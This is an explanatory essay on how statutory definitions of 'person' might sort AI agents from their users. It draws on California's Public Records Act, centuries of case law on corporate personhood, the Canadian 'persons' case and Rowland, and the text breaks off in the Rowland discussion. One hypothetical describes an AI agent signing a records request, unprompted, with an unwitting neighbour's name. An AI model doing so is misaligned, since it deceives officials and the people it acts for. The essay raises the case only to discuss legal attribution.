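# How statutory definitions of "person" sort AI agents from their users

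## What a definition of "person" does in a statute

Legislatures usually give rights and duties to a "person". The word means a human being in everyday speech, but in statutes it often covers companies too, and sometimes cities or foreign banks. Its scope depends on the legislature's definition or, if there is none, on how courts interpret it. The question now arises for AI systems, which can file a request with a public office or order goods from a shop. Idaho, Utah and North Dakota have passed laws against treating them as persons, the news outlet SAN reports in *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

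Suppose a resident of a California city wants to read the city's contracts with a towing company. She gives the job to an AI agent, an AI system that acts with little step-by-step direction. The agent finds the right office, drafts a request, submits it through the city's web form and answers the clerk's question about dates. The resident is its user, the human or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The California Public Records Act, the state's law on access to government documents, gives "every person" a right to inspect public records, with some exemptions. A city that receives a request for copies has ten days to decide whether it holds records it must release, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 1159* (2026). The clerk has a request and a deadline, but it is less clear whether a "person" made the request.

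Records offices already deal with something similar. According to CJR's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026), automated systems are flooding federal offices with requests, and yearly federal requests nearly doubled in five years to 1.5 million in 2024. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, argue that governments defending against such surges must weigh the risk of making access less fair.

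### Natural persons and legal persons

A legal person is any entity the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. This includes human beings, whom lawyers call natural persons, and corporations, which can own land, sign contracts and go to court in their own names. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told SAN that treating a corporation as a person is convenient for things like contracts and property, and that "we do that because it advances social goals." On that account, a corporation can be a person without having a mind, as long as a legislature or a court finds the treatment useful. In principle, someone could find it useful to treat software as a person too, though Froomkin thinks only "somebody silly enough" would try, because the software's makers might then argue that they were not responsible for what it did.

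An entity can be a person under one law but not under another. In 2006 the City of Long Beach asked the Los Angeles school district for records about a high school the district planned to build on the city's western edge. The district refused, arguing that a city was not a "person" under the Public Records Act. In *Los Angeles Unified School District v. Superior Court*, Justice Aldrich (2007), writing for a California appeal court, held that a city was a "person" under the Act.

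The district had a good argument. Less than a year earlier, the Supreme Court of California had held that an almost identical definition in the California False Claims Act, a law against cheating the government out of money, did not cover public bodies. The court held in *Wells v. One2One Learning* that nobody could sue a school district as a "person" under that Act, and in *State ex rel. Harris v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2006) that San Francisco was not a "person" who could use it to sue on the state's behalf. Aldrich accepted both rulings but still ruled against the district, because the two Acts have different purposes. The False Claims Act protects public money, which would be drained if school districts had to pay triple damages. The Public Records Act opens government to inspection, and Long Beach needed the records to judge how the school would affect its traffic and policing.

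So nobody can settle in general whether an AI agent is a person. The answer for the towing contracts has to come from the Public Records Act, and the resident could infer very little from it about whether her agent is a person under a tax or fraud law.

### "Means" and "includes"

When a statute uses the word *means* to define "person", the list is closed, and anything that fits none of the listed terms is excluded. The California Coastal Act, which regulates development along the shore, uses this form. In the text set out by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, "person" means individuals, companies, partnerships and other kinds of organisation, along with utilities and government bodies.

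A definition that uses "includes" covers everything it lists and may cover others. In the Public Records Act, "person" includes "any natural person, corporation, partnership, limited liability company, firm, or association", as quoted in Counsel Stack's *California § 7920.520* (2026). The list does not mention cities, but Long Beach still qualified as a "person", which could hardly have happened if the legislature had written "means" instead.

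An open list still has limits. In *Wells*, the Supreme Court of California acknowledged that the False Claims Act's list was "not necessarily comprehensive" but still excluded school districts. The court noted that every word on the list commonly refers to private individuals and entities, and that the legislature had specifically named governments elsewhere in the Act. The word "includes" in the Public Records Act's definition leaves room to argue that the resident's AI agent is a "person," but that argument would meet the same kind of objection, because every item on the list is either a human being or a body that human beings set up and run.

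Real definitions are often messier than this. CDTFA's *Fee Collection Procedures Law* (2025), a text from California's tax department, contains a statute on collecting fees that uses both devices. In it, "person" first "means" an individual or one of various kinds of business, and then "also includes" cities, counties, the state and the United States. In the Labor Code's definition, which the court quoted in *Wells*, "person" means "any person, association, organization" and so on. That list looks closed, but its first item is the word being defined, which is never explained.

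Some drafters instead try to cover every kind of entity. A statute on waste fees ends its list with "any other entity whatsoever", as printed in CDTFA's *Integrated Waste Management Fee Law* (2024). A definition for California's administrative hearings includes any "public or private organization or entity of any character", according to the statutory text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). Read without context, either phrase could include an AI agent, but the drafters were probably thinking of unusual kinds of organisation, and a court might well limit the phrases to those.

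### When the definition sits somewhere else, or nowhere

A legislature can define common words once for a whole body of legislation, as the US Dictionary Act does for the laws of Congress. A single code can also have its own general definitions. As the Supreme Court of California noted in *Wells*, the Water Code defines "person" for all its purposes. That definition names no public bodies, but the code's part on water quality widens the word to cover cities, counties, the state and the United States. A reader has to start with the provision at hand and work outwards, because a definition that governs a smaller part of the law generally displaces one that governs a larger part.

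A definition written for hundreds of provisions will not fit some of them. Drafters therefore often add a context clause, which lets a court set the definition aside where it does not fit. California's chapter on formal administrative hearings begins its definitions with "unless the context or subject matter otherwise requires", in the text on GovBuddy. A judge can use such a clause to exclude corporations from "person" in a provision that makes sense only for humans, such as one about imprisonment. A litigant can also use it to argue that "person" includes something the definition leaves out. The Public Records Act's definition begins "As used in this division" and has no context clause, so the resident's city and any court reviewing its decision have less room to depart from it.

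Some statutes, such as the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), do not define "person". If the resident had wanted federal records, her agent would have used FOIA, which requires agencies to make records available to "any person". According to the US Department of Justice's guide to FOIA, courts borrow the definition in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies work. That definition covers individuals, partnerships, corporations, associations, and public or private organizations other than federal agencies. Under it, courts have accepted requests from non-citizens and a state bank of the Soviet Union.

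When judges have no convenient definition of "person" to borrow, they look at what the word itself means. Congress left "person" undefined in the federal False Claims Act, so in *Cook County v. Chandler* (2003) the U.S. Supreme Court asked what the word meant when Congress passed the original Act in 1863. The word covered corporations by then, and the Court concluded that local governments were persons whom a private citizen could sue for defrauding the United States. The Court had already held in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000) that states were not persons under the same provision, so the provision covers Cook County but not Illinois, the state the county is in.

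Judges fill such gaps in several ways, three of which matter for AI. An ordinary-meaning reading gives a word the sense a competent reader would have given it when the law was passed. A contextual reading infers the sense from the surrounding provisions and what they assume. An updating reading applies old words to new things when the law's purpose covers them. No legislator in 1863 had software in mind, so an argument that an AI agent is a person under an old statute will usually need an updating reading.

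### One word for rights and for duties

The resident wants to use a participation right, a statutory right to take part in government. California has many, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several. When a state agency proposes a regulation without scheduling a hearing, it must let "any interested person" submit written arguments. A city council must give "members of the public" a chance to speak at its regular meetings.

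Statutes also use the word "person" to impose duties. Some begin "no person shall". California law makes it unlawful "for any person to use a bot" to deceive someone online about the bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or sway a vote.

If a statute contains both kinds of provision and one definition, that definition normally governs both. In *Harris*, the Supreme Court of California presumed that the legislature meant the same thing by "person" each time, absent signs to the contrary. Under the False Claims Act, a "person" who knowingly submitted a false claim could owe triple damages, and a "person" who exposed the fraud could sue in the government's name and keep up to half of the money. San Francisco tried to sue under the Act over funds that a title company had failed to hand over to the state. It did not qualify as a "person" who could sue, for much the same reasons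 that school districts did not qualify as "persons" who could be liable. The judges in *Wells* reasoned that the legislature had not expected public bodies to bring these suits, which helped to show that it had not meant to expose them to suits either.

If the definition of "person" leaves out AI agents, the city owes an agent no answer, and the statute's prohibitions that begin "no person shall" don't apply to it either. The exclusion matters little under the bot law, because the drafter placed the duty on whoever *uses* the bot. A duty on any person who *submits* a false document is harder to apply when an agent submitted it, because a court that wants to hold somebody responsible must find a person behind the agent. Lawyers call this step attribution, which means treating what a machine does as the act of the person who uses or deploys it.

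### Who asked for the towing contracts?

When an AI agent acts, any resulting right or duty can belong to the agent, its user, an intermediary company, or no one.

If an AI agent were the requester, it could sue over a refusal, since the Public Records Act lets "any person" sue to enforce the right to records. It would also owe the copying fees, with no money of its own to pay them. This is theoretical for now. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in June 2026 that no government agency treats AI systems as people. Lawyers worry more about an agent's duties than its rights. Sital Kalantry, a law professor at Seattle University, gave SAN the example of a self-driving car. If the car were the legal person, someone with a claim might not be able to hold the company that made it liable.

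Most people would say that the resident made the request and the agent was her tool, as a typewriter would have been. The rules for human representatives suggest when a request counts as hers. According to the Department of Justice, a lawyer may file a FOIA request for a client if the lawyer clearly indicates that the request is for a specifically identified client. One federal appeals court held that a person whose name does not appear on the request has no standing to bring the dispute to court. By analogy, the resident holds the right if the agent puts her name on the form, but may not if the agent leaves it off. Courts made these rules for lawyers and federal agencies, however, and a California city need not follow them.

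Suppose the agent belongs to a records-search company, which files under its own name and passes the documents on. The Public Records Act includes corporations in its definition of "person", so the company is the requester and the resident is its customer. In federal practice this affects the bill, because agencies base the fee category on the requester and not on a representative, as the Department of Justice's training slides, *Freedom of Information Act Procedural Requirements*, explain. If the city withholds or delays the records, the company has the right to sue, but it may not care enough about one customer's request for towing contracts to do so.

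If the agent signs with a product name and mentions neither the resident nor a company, the request names no person as the requester. A lawyer who hides a client is still a person and can make the request in their own right, but an AI agent outside the definition cannot, which gives the city an argument for ignoring the form. This hardly matters for one set of contracts, since the resident can send the request again herself. Aldrich similarly pointed out, against the Los Angeles school district, that any resident of Long Beach could have asked for the same records and given them to the city attorney.

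A duty may be harder to fix this way. The agent might sign the request with the name of an unwitting neighbour, unprompted and without the knowledge of the resident or the company that runs the agent. The governor signed California's SB 1159 in September 2026. In the text on GovBuddy, it excludes AI systems from "person" in the Public Records Act and also forbids a person to "knowingly use artificial intelligence to falsely represent" that a human being submitted something to a government agency. Unless a court attributes the agent's act, and some equivalent of knowledge, to the resident or the company, no person has broken that rule, even though the city has a forged request on file.

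## How corporations came to count as persons

The records-search company can ask for the towing contracts in its own name because California's legislature included corporations in the Public Records Act's definition of "person." Lawyers treated corporations as persons long before legislatures wrote such definitions, and judges followed that practice when a statute used the word without defining it. Whether corporations are persons under the US Constitution became a separate dispute. Courts had been interpreting statutes to cover corporations for almost three centuries before the 1886 Supreme Court case that popular accounts, which often confuse the two questions, treat as the origin of both. The distinction matters because a legislature can change a statutory definition by an ordinary vote but can't take away a constitutional right that way.

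### The word before anyone defined it

The classic description of a corporation comes from Edward Coke, an English judge and law reporter, in the Case of Sutton's Hospital (1612). Thomas Sutton had endowed a hospital and school in London. His heir challenged the gift, partly on the ground that the king had incorporated a hospital that did not yet exist. The judges upheld the gift because the king's charter could create the corporation before the hospital existed. Coke wrote that such a body rests only in the "intendment and consideration of the law". It can't commit treason or be excommunicated, because it has no soul, and it has to appear in court by attorney because it can't appear in person.

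Lawyers still describe the idea in William Blackstone's terms. His *Commentaries* (1765), the standard introduction to English law on both sides of the Atlantic, divided persons into natural ones, whom God made, and artificial ones, which human laws created for the purposes of society and government.

Neither passage settles what "person" means in a particular Act. Coke dealt with that in his commentaries on old statutes. An Act of Henry VIII made the "inhabitants" of a county pay for its bridges, and Coke counted a corporation that held land there as an inhabitant. A corporation doesn't inhabit anything in the everyday sense, but a stricter reading would have let it hold land beside the bridge and pay nothing. In *Mutual Loan Agency Ltd. v. The Attorney-General for New South Wales* (1909), in the High Court of Australia, counsel for the state traced the same treatment of the word "person"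 back to the late 1590s.

American judges inherited this approach. In *United States v. Amedy* (1826) the government prosecuted a man for destroying a ship to cheat the Boston Insurance Company. The statute applied to any owner who destroyed a ship to injure a "person" who had insured it, and the defence argued that an insurance company is not a person. The Supreme Court replied that the harm was the same whoever the insurer was. It found no authority against Coke's view and refused to write an exception into the statute, even though the penalty was death.

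Twelve years later, in *Beaston v. Farmers' Bank of Del* (1838), the U.S. Supreme Court divided over the word "person". George Beaston owed money to the Elkton Bank of Maryland, which couldn't pay its own debts. In September 1830 the Farmers' Bank of Delaware, one of Elkton's creditors, attached $500 of what Beaston owed, laying legal claim to the money while he still held it. The following July the United States, to which Elkton owed about $21,000, attached the same debt. Beaston paid the government. When the Farmers' Bank pursued him anyway, he cited an Act of 1797 that put the United States ahead of other creditors whenever a revenue officer "or other person" in its debt became insolvent.

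Justice McKinley, writing for the majority, held that the Elkton Bank was an "other person" under the Act. A corporation counts as a person, he wrote, when its circumstances are identical to those of the natural persons a statute covers, and anyone who claims an exemption has to prove it. Justice Story dissented on this point, and three colleagues shared his view. He had no doubt that a corporation is a person "in a legal and technical sense", but he thought the surrounding words excluded the bank. The Act dealt with debtors who died and left executors, who absconded or hid, who went bankrupt, or who signed over all their property. In Story's view a corporation could do only the last of these, and perhaps not even that. He thought Congress had meant only debtors who might fall into each of the four situations, whereas McKinley thought one was enough.

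The Court accepted Beaston's argument that "person" included corporations, but he still lost the case. The Elkton Bank had never handed its property over to anyone, so the government's priority never took effect and he had to pay the Farmers' Bank as well. The justices' disagreement over how to read the word continued after the case. Under McKinley's method, a provision covers a corporation if any part of it can apply to one, while Story's method requires the provision to fit the corporation as a whole.

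### Britain's definitions, from single Acts to a general one

The UK Parliament had already begun to state in statutes when corporations were covered. A criminal statute of 1827, which the Australian court printed in its report, provided that laws about offences covered "bodies corporate as well as individuals", whether as offenders or as victims, unless the subject or context conflicted with that reading. Elsewhere, drafters added definitions one Act at a time. The *Anatomy Act, 1832*, which regulated the supply of corpses for dissection, extended "Person and Party" to any society, "whether by Charter or otherwise", to remove doubts, as its drafters put it. An 1845 Act on enclosing common land defined "person" to include bodies corporate and the Queen. The *House of Lords Costs Taxation Act, 1849* has another version, with a long list of municipal, civil and ecclesiastical corporations.

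Copying out such clauses was tedious, and the copies differed. The UK's *Interpretation Act 1889*, a general interpretation statute like the US Dictionary Act, replaced much of this repetition with two rules. In provisions on criminal offences, whatever the Act's date, "person" includes a body corporate. In Acts passed after 1889, it includes "any body of persons corporate or unincorporate" for every purpose. An unincorporated club could therefore be a person under a tax Act of 1890, but not under the rule for older criminal Acts. Neither rule applies if "the contrary intention appears".

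The UK Parliament had already used almost the same wider formula in 1887, in an Act on arrangements between debtors and their creditors. The 1889 Act made including companies the default. Drafters no longer had to mention companies to be sure of including them, but had to make it clear if they wanted to leave them out. The *Interpretation Act 1978*, which consolidated the 1889 Act, keeps the formula.

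### The Dictionary Act

The U.S. Congress had adopted its own general rule on 25 February 1871, in a provision lawyers call the Dictionary Act. In laws passed from then on, the word "person" "may extend and be applied to bodies politic and corporate", unless the context showed that Congress intended "a more limited sense". The rule was a convenience for drafters, and the same sentence also let plural words cover one thing and masculine words cover women. It allowed "person" to include corporations but did not require it. Congress used "may" in that clause, although the clause just before it said that "insane person" "shall" include every lunatic.

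A few years later, when Congress gathered federal law into the Revised Statutes of 1874, it replaced "bodies politic and corporate" with "partnerships and corporations", according to the U.S. Congress' *Title 1 General Provisions*. The new wording added partnerships, which often have no corporate charter, and dropped the phrase that most naturally described cities and other public bodies.

Today's version is longer. In the U.S. Code (2016), "person" and "whoever" cover individuals and seven kinds of organisation, among them partnerships, corporations, societies and associations. Congress made most of these additions in 1948. It has amended the section since, most recently in 2012, when it removed the word "lunatic", according to the notes in the U.S. Code. In 2002 it added a separate section that defines "person" and "human being" to include every infant born alive.

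The definition of "person" now applies to "any Act of Congress", including Acts passed before it. In 1871, the context clause could only narrow the definition, but it now reads "unless the context indicates otherwise", which allows context to widen it too. However, the only bodies Congress has added to the list since 1871 are ways for people to organise themselves.

### A company that could not sit an exam

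A default rule doesn't help with a statute it doesn't fit. The best example is Britain's Pharmacy Act 1868. As quoted by the British Society for the History of Pharmacy, the Act made it unlawful "for any person to sell or keep open shop for retailing" poisons without being a registered chemist. Registration generally required passing an examination. The Act also reserved titles such as "chemist and druggist" for people on the register.

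The London and Provincial Supply Association was a company that sold drugs and poisons. A qualified chemist who owned a few of its shares ran that side of the business, and the labels carried his name. The Pharmaceutical Society, which represented the chemists, sued the company for a penalty. It argued that a company is a person, and that this one was keeping a shop for the sale of poisons without being on the register.

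The society lost in the Court of Appeal and again in 1880 in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The ban applied to "any person" unless that person was registered, so Parliament was separating people who had qualified from people who had not. A company can't sit an exam, so if "person" included companies, an Act about competence would ban every company from the trade, however many qualified chemists it employed. The judges preferred to think that Parliament had meant only persons capable of qualifying.

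The House of Lords did not need to deny that corporations are persons to decide *Pharmaceutical Society v London and Provincial Supply Association Ltd*. Lord Selborne, the Lord Chancellor, was ready to accept that "person" in a public statute includes corporations at first sight, though he added that the word's popular sense is narrower. Lord Blackburn remarked that nobody asked to name the richest person in London would name a railway company. He said that circumstances "of a slight nature in the context" might show which sense applied, and that a court should choose the sense that the Act's purpose required.

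That test can also make a company a "person", as it did in the Australian case. A Sydney company sold five-shilling tickets for monthly draws whose winners received a "loan" of up to £1,000, interest-free for fifty years. The state sued it under English lottery Acts of 1698 and 1802, which imposed a £500 penalty on any "person" who ran a lottery and made the offender punishable as a rogue and vagabond. The company argued that nobody can imprison a corporation as a vagabond, so the Acts must mean human beings. The High Court of Australia quoted Blackburn and ruled against the company, reasoning that company lotteries did the same harm as private ones and that a company could pay £500 even if it couldn't go to prison.

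The two decisions can be reconciled. A company couldn't suffer one of the punishments in the lottery Acts, but a court could drop that punishment and enforce the rest. Under the Pharmacy Act, a company couldn't meet the requirement to qualify. Dropping that requirement would have left nothing to enforce, and keeping it would have shut companies out of the trade. The lottery case is also an early example of an updating reading, since forming a company in 1698 took a special act of incorporation and few people then can have foreseen one selling lottery tickets in Sydney.

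### The gap and how Parliament closed it

The 1880 ruling protected a company that employed a qualified chemist, but its reasoning also applied to companies that did not. If "person" in the Pharmacy Act excluded companies, the Act's ban did not apply to them, and unqualified people could escape it by forming a company.

In July 1898 the Lord Chancellor told the House of Lords, according to Hansard, that he had heard of "numerous instances" of unqualified people setting up companies to trade as chemists. The Act of 1868 did not cover these companies, or general stores with a drug counter. He had drafted an amendment to apply the Act to companies, but the bill before the House dealt with the Pharmaceutical Society's internal affairs, and its sponsors had promised the Commons to keep it uncontentious. He did not move the amendment because he was told it would wreck the bill. The Interpretation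 Act had by then been in force for years, but it had not solved the problem because its definition of "person" does not apply where a contrary intention appears, and the Lords had already found one in the Act of 1868.

By the time peers debated reversing the decision, large businesses depended on it. According to Hansard, one chain had 320 shops and more than 4,000 employees. The Earl of Crewe, in charge of the bill, thought that company chemists had hardly existed before 1868, which would explain why nobody had drafted the Act with them in mind. He praised the companies' prices and fresh stock. By then the dispute was mostly about who could use the title "chemist". Lord Ebury argued that the public was safe as long as qualified staff did the work, whoever owned the shop. Crewe answered that the title was like a university degree, and that a tutor could not call himself a master of arts just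 because he employed people who held that degree.

The UK Parliament's *Poisons and Pharmacy Act 1908* settled the matter 28 years after the ruling. A company could now sell poisons if a registered chemist managed that part of the business as superintendent and the company had sent the chemist's name to the registrar. The superintendent could not do the same job for another company. Each shop needed a registered chemist on the premises, with the certificate on display. The company could call itself a chemist and druggist only if the superintendent sat on its board. Subject to those conditions, the old bans applied to companies "in like manner as they apply to an individual".

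Simply adding "including a company" to the 1868 Act would have outlawed all corporate trade. Parliament instead let companies comply by putting a named, qualified human in charge. Anyone extending a duty to a new kind of entity faces the same drafting problem, since a duty is of little use if the entity cannot perform it.

### Corporations under the US Constitution

The Dictionary Act defines words in Acts of Congress, so Congress could not have used it to settle the constitutional question. The Constitution has no definitions section, and the first disputes were not about the word "person".

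Early disputes over the legal status of corporations were about the word "citizen". Federal courts can hear a dispute between citizens of different states, and corporations wanted access to those courts because they distrusted local juries. In *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809), the bank sued Peter Deveaux, a Georgia tax collector who had seized its property when it refused to pay a state tax. The Constitutional Law Reporter's *Bank of the United States v Deveaux* explains that the Supreme Court unanimously held that a corporation was not a citizen. Chief Justice Marshall nevertheless let the bank sue based on the citizenship of its members, who were citizens of Pennsylvania.

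This worked badly for businesses with shareholders in many states, because a single shareholder from the opponent's state could keep the case out of federal court. In *Louisville, Cincinnati & Charleston Railroad v. Letson* (1844) the Court changed course and treated a corporation as a citizen of the state that had chartered it. Five justices made the change, because one had recently died and three had stood aside. According to HistoryNet, the three probably did so because they owned railroad stock. The Court limited the change to suing and being sued. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869) it refused to count a corporation as a citizen under another clause, which entitles citizens of one state to the privileges of citizens in the others.

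The word "person" became important with the Fourteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1868, chiefly to protect people freed from slavery. It forbids a state to take any person's property without due process of law or to deny any person equal protection. Railroads soon invoked the amendment to challenge taxes. California let ordinary landowners deduct a mortgage from the taxable value of their land but denied railroads the deduction, and the Southern Pacific refused to pay the tax.

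Its lawyer in the first case to reach the Supreme Court was Roscoe Conkling, a former senator who had sat on the committee that drafted the amendment. *We the Corporations* (Winkler 2018) describes his appearance in December 1882. Conkling argued that laws about "persons" had long been accepted as covering artificial persons too, and that the amendment's drafters knew this. His account of the statutes was fair. He also produced the committee's journal to suggest that its members had chosen the word with corporations in mind, but historians who later examined the journal found little to support him. The parties settled before the Court ruled.

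A similar case, *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, followed in 1886. Before oral argument, Chief Justice Waite announced that the Court did not wish to hear argument on whether the equal protection clause applied to these corporations, because all the justices thought it did. Justice Harlan, writing for the Court, did not decide that question and resolved the case on another ground. State officials had included the fences along the track in their valuation, although state law left the assessment of fences to the counties, and this error was enough to defeat the tax.

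Waite's remark survives because of Bancroft Davis, the official who prepared the Court's decisions for publication. Davis wrote to Waite to ask whether he had recorded the remark accurately. Waite confirmed that he had and left him to decide whether to print it, observing that the Court had avoided the constitutional issue. Davis printed the remark and began his headnote, the summary at the top of the report, by stating flatly that the corporations were persons under the Fourteenth Amendment.

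A headnote has no legal force, as the Supreme Court pointed out in 1906, but by then this hardly mattered. In *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway v. Beckwith* (1889), Justice Field had written that corporations were persons under the amendment and that the Court had "so held" in *Santa Clara*. The Court had not held this, but *Beckwith* was an actual opinion, so later judges could cite it alongside the earlier case. Waite did make the announcement in *Santa Clara*, and no justice is known to have objected, so accounts that call it a trick by a railroad-friendly clerk go too far. The real loss was that the Court declined to hear argument on the question, which might have led it to give some reasons and set some limits.

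Atkinson, in a dissertation on these cases, argues that corporations helped both to broaden and to limit the constitutional rights available to everyone.

*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the best-known modern case, depends less on the word "person" than its reputation suggests. The Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on corporations spending their own money on independent political advertising around elections. The majority reasoned that the First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech" without specifying a speaker, and that corporations are associations of citizens, so redefining "person" in the Dictionary Act would not have changed the result.

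### Why should a corporation be a person at all?

Coke held that a corporation is a person because the state makes it one, and that it has whatever capacities the law confers. The New York court in *Thomas v. Dakin* (1839) took this view when it identified the distinguishing feature of a corporation as "the capacity conferred", which lets a changing group of people pursue its purposes as a single individual. If the state grants this capacity, it can presumably also withhold some of it.

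The bank's lawyers in *Deveaux* told the U.S. Supreme Court that calling a corporation a "mere metaphysical being" was misleading, because it is made up of natural persons and is visible and tangible. If a corporation is simply its members, then taking its property takes theirs, and their rights protect it. Field gave this reason in 1888, when he described corporations as associations of individuals united for a special purpose. This reasoning fits a small partnership better than a large company, whose shareholders do not own its buildings or owe its debts.

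Around 1900 the German jurist Otto von Gierke and the English historian F. W. Maitland defended a third view, that an organised group is a real entity with its own will, and that the law recognises this entity rather than creating it. This view explains why people blame a company for something that no single employee decided, but it gives judges little help in deciding which groups are real enough to count as persons.

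In 1926 the philosopher John Dewey complained that lawyers had used each of these theories on both sides of the same disputes. He thought courts should ask what would follow from treating something as a person and leave its inner nature alone. The statutes support his view, since their drafters had practical aims and no single theory of the corporation accounts for all their definitions. The drafters of 1832 wanted to remove doubts, and the stated aims of the 1889 Act included "further shortening the Language used in Acts of Parliament". The 1889 definition covers unincorporated bodies, to which the state has granted no charter, and the 1845 definition covers the Queen, who is not an association.

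The statutes needed only a legislature willing to extend the word "person" and an entity that a court could identify and make pay. The idea of a grant comes closest to this, if it means only that a legislature may apply the word where it finds that useful. *Common-Law Conception of a Corporation* traces the idea itself to the practical problem of what to do with a society's common property when its members died.

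The wording of the 1889 Act matters more for an AI agent than the lack of a soul, because an agent is not a "body of persons".

### Persons for some purposes

Corporations came to count as persons through particular statutes and rulings, usually for a specific reason, such as getting a bridge repaired or protecting an insurer from fraud. None of these steps gave corporations every right a human being has. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) the Supreme Court held that a corporation could object to an unreasonable search but had no privilege against self-incrimination, so it had to hand over papers that a human being might have withheld. *Citizens United* left in place the federal ban on corporations giving money directly to candidates.

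A statute that plainly counts corporations as persons may still not give them every protection it gives individuals. A corporation can request records as a "person" under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. AT&T* (2011) that corporations have no "personal privacy" under the Act.

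## How courts read "person" by its context, 1929 to 2019

*FCC v. AT&T* is one of the leading cases, decided between 1929 and 2019, in which courts used the updating, contextual and ordinary-meaning readings. None involved a machine, but a court that has to classify an AI agent will start from them.

### Women as "persons" in Canada

The British North America Act 1867, the UK statute that served as Canada's constitution, required the Governor General to summon "qualified persons" to the Senate. In 1927 five women from Alberta, including the police magistrate Emily Murphy, petitioned for the Supreme Court of Canada to decide whether those persons could include women. The court unanimously said no in April 1928. The women appealed to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the London court that then heard Canada's final appeals.

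The case against them rested mainly on history. Under the common law, which English judges had built up over centuries, women could hold only a few public offices, such as churchwarden. A Canadian archivist had searched the lists of legislators and councillors up to 1867 and found no woman's name. British judges had also refused to read voting statutes as covering women. In 1868 they held that "every man" excluded women, although an Act of 1850 provided that masculine words included the feminine. In 1909 they held that women graduates were not "persons" who could vote for their university's member of Parliament. The judges reasoned that Parliament would not have made such a momentous change in loose or ambiguous words.

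The Privy Council's *Henrietta Muir Edwards and others v The Attorney General of Canada* (1929) reversed the Canadian court. Lord Sankey, the Lord Chancellor, distinguished the voting cases by the wording of their statutes. Both statutes excluded anyone under a "legal incapacity" without defining the phrase, so judges had to consult the common law, which barred women. The Senate provision contained no such phrase. Sankey also gave little weight to the archivist's lists, because custom would have kept any woman from claiming a seat.

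Sankey then turned to the text of the Act. "Person" in its original meaning covers both sexes, so he required those who wanted to exclude women to make the case for it. Where the drafters meant only men, they had written "male British subject", as they did for voters in the district of Algoma. Another section let "any person" use English or French in certain courts, and nobody thought this applied only to men. The Act's qualifications for senators included nationality and land, but not being male. One Canadian judge had thought the land requirement suggested that married women were excluded, but Sankey answered that a married woman could already hold land for her own use.

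A parliamentary debate of the same year offered some support for reading "person" to include women. In May 1867 John Stuart Mill tried to give British women the vote by replacing "man" with "person" in a bill before the House of Commons. His amendment failed, but it would have been pointless if everyone had understood "person" to mean only men.

*Edwards* is best known for Sankey's description of the Act as "a living tree capable of growth and expansion within its natural limits". Honickman (2018) notes in *The Original "Living Tree"* that the Supreme Court of Canada has since called the living tree "one of the most fundamental principles" of Canadian constitutional interpretation. Sankey's argument was more modest than the metaphor, which suggests that the meaning of "persons" grew to include women. He thought the word could have covered women all along and that a separate rule had kept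 them out of public office, so he updated the assumption about who could hold office and left the word's meaning alone. *Edwards* is therefore a weaker precedent for extending "person" to a party that ordinary speakers have never called one.

Sankey also based his generous reading on the kind of statute before him. He quoted a treatise according to which a tax or criminal law might need a strict reading, but a constitution for a growing country did not. The women would probably have lost if the drafters had put "male" before "persons", or had added the phrase about legal incapacity that was decisive in the voting cases.

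### Statutes that are "always speaking"

British judges read ordinary Acts in a similar way. Under the rule that a statute is "always speaking", they apply its words to the world as it is when the case arises. In *R v Ireland* (1997), the House of Lords held that "bodily harm" in an 1861 Act could include psychiatric illness. The defendant had tormented women with silent telephone calls.

Lord Wilberforce set out the limits of the rule in *Royal College of Nursing v Department of Health and Social Security* (1981). He thought an Act's existing words could cover new facts if they were of the same kind as those Parliament had legislated about, or if the Act's clear purpose would fail without covering them. In his view, courts should be slower to extend an Act designed to be restrictive, and could not fill a gap by asking what Parliament would have done if it had thought of the problem. He dissented,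 but the House of Lords adopted his approach in *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003).

*Quintavalle* concerned an Act of 1990 that regulated work on live human embryos "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists later developed a cloning technique that could produce an embryo without fertilisation, and a campaigner argued that the Act did not cover embryos made this way. The House of Lords held that the Act did cover them, because Parliament had meant to regulate live human embryos created outside the body and had mentioned fertilisation because it knew of no other way to create one.

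Lord Bingham said in that case that a court could not stretch an old Act about dogs to cover cats, but could apply it to animals that people had not regarded as dogs when it was passed and now did. An updating reading of "person" therefore depends on whether the new entity belongs to the class that the legislature was writing about. A useful purpose can support such a reading, but it can't extend the word to something outside that class.

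### A prisoners' council pleads poverty

The leading case on reading "person" by its context is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rowland v. California Men's Colony, Unit II Men's Advisory Council* (1993). Inmates at a California prison elected a council to take their complaints to the warden. In 1989 the council sued prison officials for ending free tobacco for inmates who could not afford it. It asked to proceed *in forma pauperis* ("in the manner of a pauper") under a federal statute. The statute let courts waive advance payment of fees for a "person" who swore he could not pay. The council's chairman swore that the warden did not allow the council to hold any money.

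The statute did not define "person", so the analysis started with the Dictionary Act, whose definition includes "associations". A federal appeals court accepted the argument that the council, as an association, was therefore a "person". The officials relied on the Act's context clause, under which the definition applies "unless the context indicates otherwise".

Justice Souter, writing for the majority, read "context" in that clause to mean the text around the word and the text of related Acts of Congress. It did not include the debates and reports from when Congress passed the statute, because Congress would have used a broader phrase if it had wanted courts to consider them. He read "indicates" more generously. Because it is a weaker word than "requires", a court could set the definition aside without finding that it led to an absurd result. Souter thought the clause was meant to excuse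 courts from "forcing a square peg into a round hole".

He then listed four features of the statute that fitted only human beings:

- The court "may request" a lawyer for a person who cannot afford one. Congress must have expected many applicants to argue their own cases, but for the better part of two centuries a corporation had been able to appear in federal court only through a lawyer, and the same rule applied to associations.
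- The statute spoke of "poverty". An association can be insolvent, but it cannot lack the comforts of life or fail to feed its dependents.
- The applicant had to swear an affidavit. An association cannot take an oath, and a court cannot imprison it for perjury. A fine is a weak threat to an applicant that has no money.
- The statute gave no test for when an organisation was "unable to pay". A court would have to decide whether to count the members' money as well, and Congress had offered no guidance on when to do so.

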